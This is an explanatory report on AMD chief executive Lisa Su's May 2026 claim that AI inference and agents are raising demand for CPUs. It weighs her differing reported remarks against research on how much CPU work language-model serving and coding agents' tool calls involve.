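# Lisa Su's May 2026 claim that AI inference and agents are raising demand for CPUs

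## What did Lisa Su say in Taipei, and what do the terms mean?

On 22 May 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip company AMD, spoke in Taipei at the 45th Anniversary Summit of CommonWealth Magazine, a Taiwanese business magazine. Journalists asked her how AMD could compete with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Su answered that the market was growing fast enough to need several kinds of chip, and that central processing units (CPUs) were back in demand after years of less attention. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software in every computer. Su said demand had returned because the AI industry had spent the first years of the boom building large models and was now using them.

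Su, an electrical engineer, joined AMD in 2012 and became its chief executive in 2014, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*. AMD sells CPUs for servers and personal computers, graphics processors for games and AI, and chips that customers can reprogram. If buyers and investors come to believe that AI needs many more CPUs, AMD gains orders for a product in which it is already strong, and investors gain a reason to own its shares that does not depend on AMD beating Nvidia at graphics processors.

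### The claims

Most of Su's remarks appear in Focus Taiwan's *AMD CEO says rapid AI growth brings CPUs back into focus* (2026), an English report from Taiwan's Central News Agency. The last claim below comes from *AMD蘇姿丰:AI 熱潮才剛進入球賽「第三局」* ("AMD's Lisa Su: the AI boom has only just entered the 'third inning'"), in the Chinese-language newsletter techsoda1.

- Six to twelve months earlier, CPUs were not a focus of discussion and nobody saw them as being in short supply.
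- Demand for inference (running finished AI models to get answers) and for AI agents (systems in which a model takes one action after another by itself) has changed that.
- The CPU market could grow by more than 35% a year over the next five years, which would make it about four and a half times as large.
- The data centre part of the AI infrastructure market could pass $1 trillion within three to four years.
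- A market of that size needs CPUs, graphics processing units (GPUs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), and AMD has all of them.
- AMD aims to use AI agents to halve the time it takes to develop a chip.

The $1 trillion is an addressable market, which is a seller's estimate of all buyers' yearly spending on a type of product. It is not a forecast of AMD's own sales. PR Times' *Is NVIDIA's Dominance Faltering?* (2026), a translation of the Central News Agency's longer Chinese report, gives a baseline for the CPU forecast. It reports Su as saying that the CPU market had grown by only about 3% to 4% a year over the previous three to four years, and that growth had picked up at the end of 2025. She was therefore predicting five years of growth at roughly ten times the old rate.

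### The chips and the work they do

A CPU has a modest number of fast, flexible cores, each working through its own list of instructions. One of AMD's server CPUs has up to 192 cores (AMD, 2026). A core can compare two values and run different instructions depending on the result, or switch to another job while the first waits for a disk. This makes CPUs good at running operating systems, databases and web servers, where the next step often depends on the result of the last one.

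A GPU runs many identical calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs to work out the colours of all the dots on a screen, and running a language model turned out to require much the same kind of calculation. A language model is a very large collection of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies those numbers by others billions of times, in a pattern that hardly varies and involves few decisions.

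An ASIC is a chip designed for one narrow kind of work, here AI arithmetic. Its designers can leave out circuits that a GPU has for other purposes, but this makes the chip hard to reuse if the work changes. The industry calls both GPUs and AI ASICs accelerators because they take over the heavy arithmetic from the CPU.

Training produces a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its numbers to improve its predictions. Inference uses the trained model, with those numbers fixed, to answer people's questions. An AI agent runs inference in a loop. The model selects an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model processes the result before selecting the next action. Each action, such as running code, searching a folder of files or querying a database, is a tool call.

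An AI server can be a metal box with two CPUs and eight GPUs inside. One of the CPUs, called the host CPU, receives a question, prepares the text and passes it to the GPUs. The GPUs calculate the answer piece by piece, and the host CPU turns the result back into text and sends it out. When the model is working as an agent, its output may be an instruction to test a program. The test is ordinary software, so it runs on a CPU, often in a sandbox on another server that has no GPUs. A sandbox is a sealed-off workspace that prevents faulty code from doing damage outside it. The model cannot take its next step until it receives the test result.

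A slide that AMD showed in July 2026 divides the CPUs behind agents into three classes. General-purpose servers handle web traffic, applications, databases and storage. Host CPUs sit in the GPU servers. "Agent CPU servers" run the sandboxes. The slide is sales material and AMD sells a CPU for each class, but it shows that Su's "CPU demand" covers far more than the one or two chips inside a GPU server.

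### Why GPUs had the attention

After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, the largest AI companies spent the next few years competing mainly to train bigger models, work done on GPUs at enormous scale. PR Times' *AMD CEO Lisa Su Dismisses AI Bubble Talk* (2026) reports that Su, in her conversation on stage, recalled a few companies putting all their energy and capital into training. "No one is really making money from 'training'," she said. The return comes from inference, which is when people use the models.

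Nvidia sold most of the GPUs, so discussion of AI hardware centred on Nvidia and its challengers. AMD described the market that way too. In June 2025, less than a year before the Taipei summit, *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia's in booming AI chip field* (King, 2025) reported Su's case that AMD's newest AI processors could rival Nvidia's, in a market she expected to pass $500 billion within three years. CPUs sold steadily in the meantime but drew little comment. Domino Theory, a news site that covered Su's visit, says this GPU-centred period ended around the end of 2025.

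Su's argument has a gap, because inference also uses GPUs. The analyst Jon Peddie, whose commentary *CPUs return to the AI core* broadly supports Su, writes that GPUs remain essential for large-scale inference. A move from training to inference therefore raises demand for CPUs only if answering questions and running agents takes more CPU work per GPU in use than training did. Su asserted in Taipei that it does, but the reports don't mention any measurement from her.

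### Where the accounts differ

Su spoke twice that day, first on stage with the magazine's editor-in-chief, Chen I-shan, and then in a question session with journalists. The translated Chinese report in PR Times places the question about Nvidia, and her answer about CPUs, in the session with journalists. She discussed training and the goal of halving development time on stage. Reporters used different parts of each, some in translation, and the wording varies enough to change how strong her claims are.

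Reports of Su's remarks describe the CPU's return in two ways. In the Focus Taiwan report, she says that CPUs are "back at the center of attention", which describes what the industry talks about. In the PR Times translation, she says that the CPU "has returned to a critical core position", which describes the CPU's role in the machines. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second needs evidence about what the chips do.

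In both versions, Su says only that nobody had thought CPUs scarce before, not that they had become scarce. She was more direct in remarks reported by Lee and Blanchard, who covered her visit for Reuters: "I would say the CPU market is tight." She added that demand had been much higher than anyone at AMD predicted a year earlier. "Tight" is milder than "short", and she expected AMD's supply to rise in every quarter of 2026. According to MarketBeat's summary of remarks from March 2026, she had already described CPU supply as tight and blamed a market that had grown faster than expected. If she correctly remembers what people thought six to twelve months earlier, the change came in the winter of 2025–26, which fits her remark that CPU growth picked up at the end of 2025.

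The accounts also differ on what is raising demand for CPUs. In both Central News Agency versions of her answer about Nvidia, Su credits inference alone. When someone asked her about CPUs in AI racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, she named agents as well. Lee and Blanchard also report that she named both. The difference matters because an agent that runs a hundred tests puts a very different load on a CPU than a chatbot that answers one question.

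Su said less about ASICs than summaries of the event suggest. She said that a market of this size will require CPUs, GPUs and ASICs, and that at AMD "we have all of these components", but no report has her saying that inference or agents are raising demand for ASICs. The Reuters report does not mention ASICs. Three days earlier, according to Zheng and Lv's *Daily AI Users to Top Five Billion in Five Years*, she had told developers in Shanghai that agents need "not just a single type of computing power". The remark about ASICs reads most naturally as part of her usual pitch that AMD's advantage over Nvidia is its broader range of products.

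Peddie's account, which draws on the Focus Taiwan report, extends the list further, saying Su named memory, networking and advanced packaging (joining several pieces of silicon into one working chip) alongside the three chip types. Su did talk about packaging that day, in connection with AMD's investment of more than $10 billion in Taiwan, but the Central News Agency reports do not include it in her answer about Nvidia. Peddie's own description of AMD's products lists CPUs, GPUs, adaptive chips and AI accelerators, but does not use the word ASIC.

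The reports also differ, though less, on Venice, AMD's new server CPU. Focus Taiwan lists its intended uses as cloud computing, throughput and "head node" work, which is another name for the host CPU's job. The Chinese report lists versions for the cloud, host nodes and agents, which is closer to the three classes of server on AMD's July slide. Either way, Su's point was that AMD would sell a family of CPUs, each designed for a different job.

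### The goal of halving development time

The sixth claim has the weakest support. According to techsoda1, AMD has usually taken two to three years to bring a leading-edge chip from planning to mass production, but it has now brought AI agents into its core design work and aims to halve that time. This passage comes right after a quotation from Su about needing every kind of computing architecture, but it is in the newsletter's own words. It gives no date for the goal and does not name the first chip that would benefit.

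A search in Chinese and English found no article or recording from CommonWealth Magazine, and no other source that repeats the goal, including Taiwanese dailies. The other reports of the day also omit it. *AMD to promote packaging ecosystem* (Wang, 2026), in the Taipei Times, is mostly about the investment in Taiwan. FTV News' *AMD CEO Lisa Su talks AI industry trends, opportunities for Taiwan* (2026) quotes Su's stage remarks at some length, including her comment that AI is in the third of nine innings, but has nothing on chip design. These omissions are only weak evidence that Su didn't mention the goal, since the reports are short and a line about engineering schedules is easy to cut.

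Where it can be checked against other reports, techsoda1 gets the substance of the conversation right, including the baseball comparison and the line about nobody making money from training. It is less careful with figures, putting the Taiwan investment at "up to" $10 billion when AMD had announced more than $10 billion. It could also have misreported a hope or an example as a company target.

AMD's own publications support part of the claim. *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design*, by Alex Starr, who leads an applied AI team at AMD, confirms that the company uses agents in its engineering work. But the target AMD has published, in *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer*, is a tenfold gain in engineering productivity over time. Productivity is how much work an engineer gets done, and a company can use such a gain to design more chips, or more complicated ones, without finishing any of them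 sooner. Su probably said something in Taipei about using agents to shorten chip development, but "half" rests on one paraphrase.

### What AMD stands to gain

AMD was already profiting from the trend that Su described. Its CPU business grew by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026, and the company told investors to expect 70% growth in the second, according to Quartr's *AMD (AMD) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* (2026). This growth shows that demand was real, but it also gave Su a reason to want customers and shareholders to think the demand would last. By July, Constantin's *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs* (2026) was using the argument about agents and CPUs to explain AMD's rise towards a trillion-dollar market value.

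The same interest shapes how Su talks about GPUs. When analysts asked in early May whether demand for CPUs would eat into the GPU market, she called the two "complementary", as Hwang reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. AMD sells both, so this answer hurts neither business, though it may still be correct.

TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* collected statements similar to Su's from Intel, TSMC and Google in the spring of 2026. On 23 April Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said customers were telling Intel that the CPU becomes very important when they move from training to inference. Intel is AMD's main rival in server CPUs and has the same reason to say so, while TSMC manufactures AMD's chips and earns more when AMD sells more. Google's statement is more useful evidence, because Google has to pay for the servers in its own data centres.

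## What does a CPU do when a model answers a request?

Su's argument depends on how much CPU work goes into answering questions. Following one question through a server shows which chip handles each step. In the simplest case, a chat with no agent, a person types a question and the answer appears a few words at a time. A serving program organises the work, and most of the experiments below used a popular open-source one called vLLM.

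### The path of a chat request

1. Receiving the question (CPU). Web-server software accepts the connection, unpacks the message and adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's earlier answers.
2. Turning text into tokens (CPU). A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* shows GPT-5's tokeniser, the program that does this job, splitting "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens. "The" becomes 976, and the full stop becomes 13.
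3. Queueing and batching (CPU). A scheduler picks which of the waiting requests the GPU will process together. Such a group is a batch.
4. Looking up stored context (CPU). The scheduler checks whether the GPU's memory still holds results from an earlier request that began with the same text.
5. Processing the prompt (GPU). The GPU runs the model over all the new tokens at once, a stage called prefill. It doesn't start by itself. The CPU launches the work by telling the GPU which small programs, called kernels, to run.
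6. Choosing the next token (GPU, then CPU). The GPU calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary and picks one, although some set-ups leave the picking to the CPU. The CPU collects the token, checks whether the answer is complete, updates its records and launches the next round. This stage is called decoding, and it repeats for every token in the answer.
7. Streaming the answer (CPU). The server turns each token number back into text and sends it to the user.

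The time to first token is the wait before the first word appears. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) defines it as covering the CPU's preparation, any time in the queue and the prefill. The model then generates the rest of the answer by decoding, which usually takes much longer.

The CPU does work before the GPU can begin and again after every token, so a slow CPU can leave a much more expensive GPU idle. Red Hat, a software company that helps develop vLLM, nevertheless compares the CPU's role in a traditional chatbot to a receptionist's.

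### The KV cache

For each token, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values. To work out the next token, the GPU compares the current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens to measure how relevant each one is, then combines their values, weighted by relevance. These keys and values don't change as the answer grows, so the GPU computes them once and keeps them in its memory, in a store called the KV cache.

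Prefill fills the cache, and decoding reads all of it for every new token. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of Nvidia's H100 GPU, explains that calculation speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decoding.

The cache can also save work between requests. With each follow-up question, the server receives the whole conversation again, with the new text at the end. vLLM cuts the prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and computes a short fingerprint of each. If a fingerprint matches that of a stored block, the GPU can reuse that block and run prefill only on the rest. Engineers call this prefix caching.

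Prefix caching saves the GPU a lot of work, but the CPU much less. The fingerprints come from token numbers, so the CPU has to tokenise the entire conversation before it can look up which parts are already in the cache. Tokenising only the new text can produce the wrong tokens, because a tokeniser joins common neighbouring pieces into longer ones. If the old text ends in "sun" and the new text starts with "flower", the correct result may be one token rather than two.

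### Why faster GPUs make the CPU matter more

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes what happens when only one part of a job gets faster. Suppose the CPU takes a fraction *s* of a request's time and the GPU part becomes *k* times faster. The CPU's new share is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*).

Suppose a request takes 1,000 milliseconds and the CPU accounts for 50 of them, or 5%. A GPU four times as fast cuts the other 950 milliseconds to 237.5. The whole request now takes 287.5 milliseconds, and the CPU's unchanged 50 make up about 17% of it. The fourfold increase in GPU speed therefore makes the request only about 3.5 times as fast. However fast the GPU, the request would still take at least 50 milliseconds.

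In this example, the CPU does no more work per answer than before. But the faster GPU can handle up to four times as many requests an hour, and the CPU has to prepare all of them. Faster GPUs therefore increase the CPU work per GPU. Total CPU work depends on how many requests people send and how long they are.

The formula also assumes that the steps run one after another, but modern serving software overlaps them, so the CPU prepares the next round while the GPU works on the current one. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) points out that the CPU's work still adds delay if it takes longer than the GPU's. A faster GPU therefore gives the CPU less time to finish without causing a delay.

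Serving many users at once also raises the CPU's share of the work. A GPU can process a batch of requests in one pass through the model, so its time per request falls as the batch grows. The CPU has to tokenise each prompt and keep separate records for each user, so its work per request falls much less.

A longer prompt gives the CPU more text to tokenise, but it normally gives the GPU more prefill to do as well, so the CPU's share of the work hardly changes. That share rises when a long prompt is already in the cache, because the GPU then skips most of the prefill.

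### How much of a request is CPU time?

*CPU-GPU Co-Design for Agentic LLM Inference* (Luo, 2026) provides the most widely useful breakdown. Andy Luo is a director in AMD's Artificial Intelligence group, according to his profile, *Andy Luo*, on the company's developer blog. He published the study on his own site and put the scripts and data in a public repository.

Luo ran MiniMax-M2.5, a 230-gigabyte model, on two of AMD's MI300X GPUs with vLLM. The workload came from 739 anonymised conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He did not run the agents' tools, so the results describe the model server alone. He timed eight combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, four of which show the pattern:

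| Requests at once | Prompt length (tokens) | CPU work and waiting | Whole request | CPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.05 s | 8.5 s | 0.6% |
| 16 | 32,000 | 0.56 s | 8.9 s | 6.2% |
| 32 | 32,000 | 1.13 s | 9.6 s | 11.6% |
| 32 | 100,000 | 3.89 s | 26.0 s | 14.9% |

The CPU share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% for a single request, whether the prompt had 1,000 tokens or 100,000, but it rose with the number of users.

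Luo's "CPU share" can overstate the CPU's work because it counts everything before prefill as CPU time, including time in the queue, and a request may be in the queue because the GPU is busy. In a separate test, tokenising about 100,000 tokens took only 220 milliseconds. Luo attributes about 94% of the 3.89 seconds to scheduling and queueing, but he did not measure how much of that was the scheduler working and how much was requests waiting for the GPU.

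Some of it may well have been a shortage of GPU memory. Luo puts the KV cache for a 100,000-token conversation at about 12 gigabytes. Thirty-two separate conversations of that length would need 384 gigabytes, which is all the memory the two GPUs have, and the model already fills more than half of it. Unless the conversations shared a lot of text, some had to wait for space.

This undermines Luo's conclusion that 3.89 seconds would remain if GPU time fell to zero. The part of that time spent waiting for a busy GPU would disappear too, so the true minimum is lower. He also made an error in the other direction by counting all of decoding as GPU time, even though the CPU does some work after every token. The breakdown is also rough in places. A single request with a 100,000-token prompt spent 131 milliseconds on all its steps before prefill, less than the 220 milliseconds that tokenising alone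 took in the separate test.

Intel has used the same study to promote its own CPUs. In *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an article for Intel's newsroom, Eibschitz Segal cites the rise from under 1% to 15% and acknowledges that most of it was scheduling and queueing: "A faster core can execute work faster. It cannot make a queue disappear." Luo's advice to companies that only serve models is "Buy the best GPU, CPU barely matters." This advice doesn't hurt his employer much, since AMD sells GPUs too, but someone trying to promote CPUs would be unlikely to write it.

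### When the context is already stored

Tokenising looks far more important in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with one H100 GPU, vLLM and its standard tokeniser. For a 40,500-token prompt to Qwen3 32B, tokenising took 1% of the time to first token with an empty cache and 49% once the cache held nearly all of the prompt. For a 130,000-token prompt to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 2% to 67%.

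The 49% figure comes from one model, and the share can be higher. In a later test with almost entirely cached prompts of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, the standard tokeniser took between 56% and 76% of the time to first token.

These percentages are consistent with Luo's finding that tokenising takes under 1% of a request, because he divided by the time for the whole answer and Siavashi and colleagues divided by the wait for its first token. In Luo's single request with a 100,000-token prompt, decoding took 20.8 of the 24.5 seconds. A slow tokeniser might noticeably delay the start of an answer but would add little to the total time.

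Much of the delay also came from the software. When Siavashi and colleagues replaced the standard tokeniser with gigatoken, a faster program that also runs on the CPU, tokenisation took at most 15% of the time to first token. Extra cores would not have achieved this for a single request, since the standard tokeniser processes each request on one core.

The effect on capacity is greater when one server tokenises for many GPUs. The same experimenters tested Dynamo, Nvidia's software for distributing requests across a fleet, with simulated GPUs and prompts of about 121,000 tokens. They required 99% of requests to receive a first token within two seconds. Replacing the standard tokeniser with gigatoken raised the number of GPUs one Dynamo front end could serve from two to 32.

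A company running the slow tokeniser at this scale would need many more CPUs, but it could avoid buying most of them by changing one piece of software. Part of today's demand for CPUs in inference could therefore disappear quickly.

The prompts in these tests are also much longer than those in most chats. To show that such lengths are realistic, the paper cites a trace of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions, in which the median call to the model had about 119,000 tokens in the cache and only 875 new ones. Repeated questions about a very long document would produce a similar pattern, but a simple request such as asking for a recipe would not.

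### When CPU cores run short

*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, by Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), provides the strongest evidence that a CPU can hold back expensive GPUs. They split models across four or eight GPUs, sent the server a steady stream of requests and timed one extra request alongside it. They repeated the test with different numbers of CPU cores, from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU.

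Under long-prompt loads, servers with the fewest CPU cores took 1.47 to 7.11 times as long to produce the first token as servers with plenty of cores. Some servers with too few cores did not answer within the 200-second limit.

This is partly because GPUs sharing a model have to exchange results repeatedly, and none can continue until every result has arrived. If a busy CPU launches the work on one GPU late, the others wait. In the group's measurements, the GPUs' arithmetic took almost exactly as long with 6 CPU cores as with 32, but the exchanges took 3.47 times as long with 6. An ordinary monitoring tool would have shown the waiting GPUs as busy.

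The results also fit Amdahl's law. Qwen3 30B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so each step takes the GPU less time. It overloaded the server at two to four requests a second, while the same hardware could run the much larger Llama 3.1 70B at higher rates. The group attributes this mainly to the CPU's work taking up a larger share of each step.

Other programs on the same machine can cause similar trouble. In the *Blink* tests, Siavashi and colleagues ran a file-compression program on the CPU of a server whose single H100 was answering chat requests. Under the heavier of two loads, output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 0.15 seconds for a first token without the compression program, and at least about 21 seconds with it.

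These results don't show that the world has too few CPUs, because Chung and colleagues deliberately withheld cores that their servers had. They also examined 4.65 million job records from two university clusters and found that CPU shortages were common when users shared a server, partly because some requested a single core for four or eight GPUs. Shortages were rare when one job had the whole machine. Fixing the problem is also cheap. At the cloud prices Chung and colleagues quote, adding 16 virtual CPUs to a server with eight H100s would raise its hourly cost by about 1.5%.

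### Moving work off the CPU, and onto it

Engineers are already trying to move some of these steps off the CPU. Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues built GraphTok, a tokeniser that runs on the GPU. In tests where the standard tokeniser took 56% to 76% of the time to first token, GraphTok took 1.4% to 2.5% and produced identical tokens. The Dynamo front end could handle traffic for 56 GPUs with GraphTok, compared with 32 with gigatoken.

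*Blink* goes further by handing incoming requests to a network card with its own processors and giving scheduling, batching and KV cache management to a program that runs permanently on the GPU. The host CPU then has no part in producing tokens. Even with nothing else running on the server, this raised output by up to 2.1 times and cut energy per token by up to 48.6%. Chung and colleagues consider such designs promising, but warn that they require much deeper changes to serving software than adding CPU cores does.

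Smaller improvements reach users sooner. Prefix caching once used enough CPU time that vLLM's developers left it off by default. They have since rewritten it, and it now reduces throughput by less than 1% even when the cache never contains anything useful.

Some work is moving from GPUs to CPUs. *DualPace* (2026) describes a server that decodes some requests on the CPU and keeps their KV caches in main memory, which relieves a GPU whose memory is full. Red Hat also sees a growing role for small models that run entirely on CPUs where a GPU would be too expensive or data must stay on the premises. It still recommends GPUs for large models with many simultaneous users.

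### How much CPU demand comes from inference alone?

Ordinary inference supports a modest version of Su's claim. Every GPU server needs a host CPU, so companies buy more host CPUs as they install more GPUs for inference. Faster GPUs and more users per GPU also increase the work each host has to do. Chung and colleagues saw a risk of slowdowns below about four to eight cores per GPU, but their own eight-GPU servers already had 64 cores, or eight per GPU. Better use of existing cores would solve many of the problems they found.

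That makes it hard to attribute a sudden CPU shortage to chat alone. It also weakens Su's answer about Nvidia, in which she credited only inference. None of these experiments compared inference with training, so they can't confirm that the shift from training to inference raised CPU work per GPU.

The CPU's share is largest when prompts are long and almost entirely cached. Coding agents constantly produce such prompts because they send their whole history back to the model after each action. The actions also require CPUs.

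## How much of an AI agent's work runs on CPUs?

An agent acts through ordinary software, which runs on CPUs. AMD's *Why Is Everyone Talking About CPUs and Agentic AI*, a marketing document, predicts that companies will need more CPUs as they adopt agents, because one request to an agent can create dozens of tasks for CPUs. It is true almost by definition that a request can create many such tasks, but whether companies will need more CPUs depends on how much computing the tasks involve and whose computers do it.

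### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a date calculator that gives wrong answers in leap years. The agent is a program that often runs on the programmer's own computer and exchanges text with a model in a data centre.

1. Building the request (CPU). The agent program adds standing instructions and a list of available tools to the programmer's message, then sends everything to the model's server.
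2. Choosing an action (GPU). The model generates a short instruction to open the file that contains the calculator. The server's host CPU handles the tokenising and scheduling around this step.
3. Reading the file (CPU). The agent program interprets the instruction, checks that it has permission, opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation.
4. Choosing an edit (GPU). With the earlier conversation already in its KV cache, the GPU processes only the new text. The model generates replacement lines of code.
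5. Making the edit (CPU). The agent program writes those lines to the disk and reports back.
6. Choosing a test (GPU). The model generates a command that starts the project's tests.
7. Running the tests (CPU). This may occupy one core for a moment or many cores for ten minutes.
8. Reading the failure (GPU). One test still fails, and the error message becomes new input. The model generates another edit, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the model gives up.

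Everything from the programmer's message to the agent's final answer is one turn, and a session can have many turns.

A real example comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. They published part of the timeline of a turn in which tools kept failing and the agent kept trying again. It took 36 model calls and 35 tool calls in all, including these:

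| Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|
| 9.1 s | Read a file, 0.076 s |
| 4.0 s | Build the program, 0.028 s |
| 3.8 s | Get the list of errors, 0.030 s |
| 6.9 s | Run a command, failed |
| 4.3 s | Get the list of errors, 0.044 s |
| 5.9 s | Edit a file, 1.0 s |
| 7.4 s | Build the program, 0.052 s |
| 12.1 s | Run a command, 0.017 s |

These eight model calls took 53.5 seconds, and the seven tool calls with a recorded time took about 1.2 seconds. The timeline gives no duration for the failed command, which could have been the slowest step. Across the Copilot data, the 95th-percentile duration was 48 times as long for failed terminal commands as for successful ones.

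While the CPU runs an agent's tests, the GPU can answer other people's requests, although the agent's KV cache may still take up some GPU memory. The CPU can switch to other jobs while the model generates text, unless the operator has reserved its cores for the agent's sandbox.

### Where the 90.6% figure comes from

YK Research, an investment site, says CPUs account for 90.6% of an agent's latency, the time from request to answer, and calls this figure the "quantitative backbone" of its case for CPUs. The figure is a maximum from the first version of a paper that has since changed a good deal.

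Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025), in *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, measured five systems that combine a model with tools. Raj and Krishna are at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Wang is at Intel. The paper first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in April 2026.

| System | Task | Work outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Answering factual questions | Searching a very large collection of web text |
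| Toolformer | Solving maths problems | Asking WolframAlpha's online calculator |
| ChemCrow | Answering chemistry questions | Finding and reading scientific papers |
| Web agent, built with LangChain | Answering questions from the web | Searching, then summarising pages on the CPU |
| SWE-Agent | Writing code | Running terminal commands and Python programs |

The tests in the first version ran on a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. Haystack spent between 84.5% and 90.6% of its time searching, depending on the set of questions. A search took six to eight seconds, and the model wrote the answer in less than half a second. In the revised version, the range for Haystack is 81% to 89%.

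Haystack's share is so high partly because it uses exact search, which compares the question with every document in the collection. Many search systems use an approximate method that checks only the documents most likely to match. Raj and colleagues chose exact search because an earlier study found that it led to more accurate answers, and they ran it on the CPU because the collection was far too big for the GPU's memory.

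Haystack's model was also very quick. A typical model call in the Copilot data takes 5.3 seconds. If Haystack's model had taken that long, an eight-second search would have been about 60% of the total time.

The revised version covers two machines, one of which pairs Nvidia's Grace CPU with an H200 GPU, and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its results vary widely by workload and machine, which the headline number doesn't reflect. In Toolformer, the model took 77% to 88% of the time, leaving little for the tools. SWE-Agent is the closest of the five to the coding agents many programmers use. There, running code took 25% to 38% of the time on the machine with the weaker GPU and up to 65% on the machine with the stronger one.

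The faster GPU could account for that difference by itself. Suppose running code takes 38% of a task's time. If the model then runs three times as fast, the code's share rises to about 65% by Amdahl's law, although the CPU does the same work as before.

Small models, like fast GPUs, increase the share of an agent's running time spent on tools. Companies often run coding agents on models much larger than 32 billion parameters, which usually need more GPU time per step, so the same tools would take up a smaller share. Raj and colleagues reasonably argue that small models suit many agents, because the tools supply facts and calculations that the model would otherwise have to get right by itself. If developers use small models for routine steps and GPUs keep getting faster, the tools' share in everyday use will move towards the laboratory results.

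Intel's involvement is another reason for caution. Intel sells server CPUs, Raj did the work during an internship there, and the revised version has two Intel co-authors. The first version states that it concentrated on CPU-heavy requests. However, the revision lowered the most quotable number and includes a machine with a rival's CPU, and the Toolformer result would do little to help Intel sell CPUs.

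### Tools that wait and tools that compute

In the first version, Raj and colleagues counted all time spent on tools as "tool processing" on CPUs. For Toolformer, that included the 1.4 to 1.7 seconds it took to get an answer from WolframAlpha, whose servers did the calculation while the local CPU was almost idle. ChemCrow's 4.0 to 10.1 seconds of literature search also included time spent downloading papers.

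When Raj and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests to as many as 128, calls to WolframAlpha and web page fetches took hardly any longer, because one CPU can wait for many replies at once. Summarising the pages, however, required the CPU to compute, and its average time rose from 2.9 seconds with 64 requests to 6.3 seconds with 128 because there were more processes than cores. For the throughput tests in the revised version of their paper, they replaced network fetches with stored files, which removed most of the waiting.

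Energy is a better guide than latency to how much work a CPU does, because a core waiting for a website uses little power. On the machine with the Grace CPU, Raj and colleagues measured how much energy each system used above the idle level. The CPU's share was 61% for Haystack and 11% to 18% for Toolformer. For SWE-Agent, it was 10% to 16% with up to eight requests at once and 33% with 128. They calculated the CPU's energy by subtracting the GPU's power from the whole module's, so these figures may include other parts of the module.

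SWE-Agent's CPU therefore used between a tenth and a third of the extra energy, even though running code took up to 65% of the time on one machine. Energy is an imperfect measure of work, because a CPU and a GPU do very different amounts of arithmetic per joule, but these figures don't support the idea that nine-tenths of an agent's work happens on CPUs.

### Scheduling the same chips better

Raj and colleagues also tried to shorten the delays without adding hardware. Their first method limited how many requests ran at once. They doubled the number until another doubling raised output by less than 10%. On the Intel machine the limit was 64, so they ran 128 requests as two groups of 64.

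The first group then finished in roughly half the time, and the second finished about when all 128 would have otherwise. The median time fell from 11.21 to 5.32 seconds for the web agent and from 65.08 to 37.82 seconds for SWE-Agent.

The revised version extends this into a method called COMB, in which the CPU starts running tools for the second group of requests while the GPU works on the first. This requires spare CPU cores. On a separate test machine with only 16 cores, splitting the web agent's requests into two groups cut the first group's finishing time from 51.5 to 26.4 seconds. Overlapping the groups raised it to 40.1 seconds because they competed for the same cores.

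A second method, MAS, handles mixed traffic by limiting CPU-heavy and GPU-heavy requests separately, with a shared reserve for sudden surges in requests. This keeps a request that mainly needs the GPU from waiting behind a long line of searches. In a test on the 16-core machine, where a quarter of the requests were GPU-heavy, their median time fell by a factor of up to 10.1. The machine's total output rose by at most 6%.

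According to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, the scheduling methods achieve up to 1.8 times lower latency overall under sustained load. The benefit is mostly shorter waits, since the machine completes about the same number of requests. A company whose CPUs are already full would therefore gain little capacity.

### What coding agents do in everyday use

Raj and colleagues chose their tasks from benchmarks. Two records of everyday coding show how often agents use tools and how long the tools take.

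In the larger study, Liu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, analysed a sample of US Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The sample covers 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million people, with 761 million model calls and 775 million tool calls, or about one tool call per model call. The agent started 87% of the model calls, usually after receiving a tool result, and the user's messages started the rest.

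Most of the tool calls were short. File reads made up 35% of all calls, and the median call took 166 milliseconds. The mean was 16.7 seconds, about a hundred times as long, because some terminal commands and builds ran for minutes. Terminal commands and builds made up 22% of the calls and, based on their frequency and average durations, about 92% of all tool time.

Liu and colleagues report that the model took 85.4% of the time and tools took 4.7%. These shares must leave out most of the time that people spent reading, thinking or doing something else, because in sessions with more than one turn, the agent spent a median of 80.1% of the time waiting for its user. In those sessions, the model took a median of 13.7% of the time and tools took 2.0%.

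A smaller dataset seems to contradict this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) includes about 4,300 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The sessions come from the researchers' own group, and most of the researchers are at the University of Washington. The earlier figures on long, cached prompts come from the same dataset.

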